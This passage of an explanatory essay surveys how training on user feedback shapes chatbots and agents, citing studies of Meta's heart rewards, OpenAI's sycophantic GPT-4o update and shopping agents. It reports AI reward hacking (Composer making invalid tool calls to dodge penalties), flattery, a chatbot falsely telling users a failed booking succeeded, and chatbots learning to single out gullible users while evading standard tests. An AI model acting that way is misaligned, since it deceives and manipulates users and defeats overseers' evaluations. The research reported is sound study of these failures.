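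*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different failure at Meta. People put a heart on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained a model to predict which ones. Using these predictions as part of the chatbot's reward raised the number of hearts by up to 28% in a live test. But giving hearts more weight lowered the chatbot's helpfulness scores, and too much weight produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation, which may be why saying goodbye earned more of them.

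Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. But they measured that link before training the chatbot to earn hearts, and it may not hold for a chatbot that prompts users to give them.

Cursor's model, Composer, affected which of its own failures counted in training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it got no penalty for them. This is selection, and Cursor fixed it by counting invalid requests as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, who complain when the work isn't done. That should be true of broken code, but users may enjoy flattery and not complain about it.

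### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

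OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April it was clear the model's behavior was a problem. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

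The episode shows that feedback depends on what a chatbot says, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. That is enough to make thumbs-up ratings a poor proxy, even if users' tastes and habits never change. The episode is weaker evidence of reaction, in which those tastes and habits do change in response to the chatbot. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but neither post follows the same users' ratings over time, and the update lasted only a few days. Nor does either post suggest anticipation, in which people press thumbs-up to change ChatGPT's later replies. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several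 things at once.

What users write about ChatGPT provides some evidence that they react to its behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed the chatbot's flattery stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Their withdrawal could make the next round of feedback more misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 users approve of 80% of flattering replies, the other 40 approve of 30%, and everyone approves of 60% of candid replies. Flattering and candid replies then both average 60% approval. If half of the 40 stop conversing, average approval of flattering replies rises to 67.5%, even though no user likes them more than before.

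Knowing about sycophancy offers some protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates people who reason perfectly from what a chatbot tells them. Those who suspected the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to become convinced of something false, but some still did. Extreme sycophancy was easy for them to detect, so public warnings may work less well against a chatbot that flatters only moderately.

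### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot trained on user feedback can also learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

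In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, in a therapy-like conversation. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others sensible advice.

A small example shows why it matters whether a chatbot can recognize gullible users. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouragement raises their ratings by 0.4 but lowers everyone else's by 0.4. A chatbot that can't tell users apart would lower its average rating by 0.384 if it encouraged everyone. One that can would raise its average by 0.008 if it encouraged only the gullible users. An average over all users would barely show this change in behavior, and in the experiment standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect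 it either.

Williams and colleagues tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Paid raters are harder for a chatbot to target, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Personal memory makes users easier to target, because it gives the chatbot more information about each of them.

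The study involved no real people, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of the simulated users gullible. It is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit such users, but not that a deployed chatbot has done so. The chatbots had the same incentive that recommenders have to shift people's preferences. But they exploited weaknesses that users already had, and nearly all the training optimized only one or two exchanges ahead.

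### Steering a shared model with honest ratings

Even if every rater is honest and indifferent to the result, whoever assigns replies to raters can influence what a model learns. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to judge replies about health unsafe, and Bob, who tends to judge replies about politics unsafe. If Alice rates a political reply and Bob rates a health reply, both replies will probably pass. If they swap, both will probably fail. Either way, each person rates one reply and each reply gets one rating, so counting ratings wouldn't reveal the difference.

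Liu and colleagues tested this by choosing which existing ratings a model could learn from. In one test, 48 people had rated how hazardous road scenes looked in short videos. Compared with assignments that ignored past ratings, steering upwards raised the trained model's scores by about 3.6 points out of 100, and steering downwards lowered them by about 3.5. Fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored people's judgments narrowed the gap. With ratings of chatbot safety, steering raised the share of replies that the model flagged as unsafe by between 5 and 63 percentage points across four set-ups, though one of the smaller increases could have been chance. These were simulations on recorded ratings, so they show that a company or contractor could steer a model this way, but not that any has done so.

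Users who want to steer a shared model have an advantage over paid raters, because they can choose which replies to rate. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that even one user's votes could change a model's behaviour for everyone. An organised group, like the readers who promote neglected authors on TikTok, might therefore have some influence over a chatbot that learns from votes. A company that relies on paid raters is less exposed to such campaigns, but it has to trust whoever assigns the work.

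### Retraining on a model's own output

Text that chatbots write ends up online, where companies may collect it to train later models. This loop can be surprisingly stable. Hardt considers a language model that predicts the next word and retrains on a mixture of real text and text from its latest version. If λ is the share written by the model, P its current prediction and P* the true frequency in real text, then with unlimited data

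P(next) = (1 − λ)P* + λP.

Each round multiplies the error by λ. Suppose "sharpener" follows "knife" 60% of the time in real text, but the first model assigns it a probability of 20%. If a fifth of the training text is real, λ is 0.8, and the predicted probability rises to 28% after one round, 34% after two, and about 56% after ten.

The share of real text can shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. The error still disappears if the share is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half the original error remains forever if it is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Keeping all the old text makes progress much slower. If a fifth of each round's additions are real, halving the error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds. With no real text, the model in this theory doesn't change. In practice, training data are limited, so a rare phrase missing from one round's text can disappear permanently.

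This is a good reason to doubt that training on machine-written text must end in collapse. But the result assumes that the machine-written share is a fair sample of what the model writes, and people choose what to post. Suppose 20% of human-written replies are flattering, a fifth of the training data is human-written, and people post a flattering chatbot reply twice as often as a plain one. If x is the model's share of flattering replies, retraining changes it to

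0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 2x/(1 + x),

which settles at about 0.70. The model then fits its data perfectly, yet it flatters people three and a half times as often as human writers do.

Training on ratings differs again, because it favours the responses that score highest instead of copying the proportions in the data. Designers often limit this with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier model, as Han and colleagues did. Like the penalty in the promotion example, it can restrain feedback, but it also keeps the chatbot close to the earlier model, including its faults.

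### Agents that choose for people

AI agents could also respond to recommender systems on the user's behalf. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated shoppers whose agents asked several platforms for suggestions and ranked the replies. The suggestions included an item the shopper was known to like in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 20% when the shopper had to pick one platform first. But the third of platforms that exaggerated their claims took 73–78% of the top places. When agents tracked whether each platform's earlier claims had proved true, that share fell to 36–41%.

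*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar market as a repeated game. The agent subtracts a correction from each platform's claim, based on how much that platform has exaggerated before. Suppose a platform always claims that its items are worth 1 when they are worth 0.4. If the agent moves its correction halfway to the latest exaggeration after each purchase, it values the next three items at 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475. Without corrections, there is an equilibrium in which every platform makes the highest possible claim and the agent can only choose at random.

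Corrections work if each platform exaggerates by a fairly steady amount and the agent buys often enough. Each purchase tests only one platform, so the number of purchases needed grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In an experiment based on Amazon data, corrections helped, but shoppers still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

The agents in both studies react to past purchases rather than buying or refusing items to influence later offers, so neither study shows that agents make anticipation more common. Agents could do so, because software can easily compare future feeds for every video, as Ruth did for one cat video. An agent may even be more strategic than its owner, since the language models that imitated Netflix users greatly overstated how often those users tried to steer recommendations. But an agent that can tell each platform what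 Ruth wants gives her less reason to hide her tastes.

Agents should at least make anticipation easier to study. A researcher can copy an agent, change only the information it has been given about how a platform learns, and compare the two copies' choices, which is impossible with a person. Platforms can use the same method to find out which claims persuade the agent. If millions of people use the same agent, one software update could change its behaviour for all of them at once and make a platform's past data out of date.
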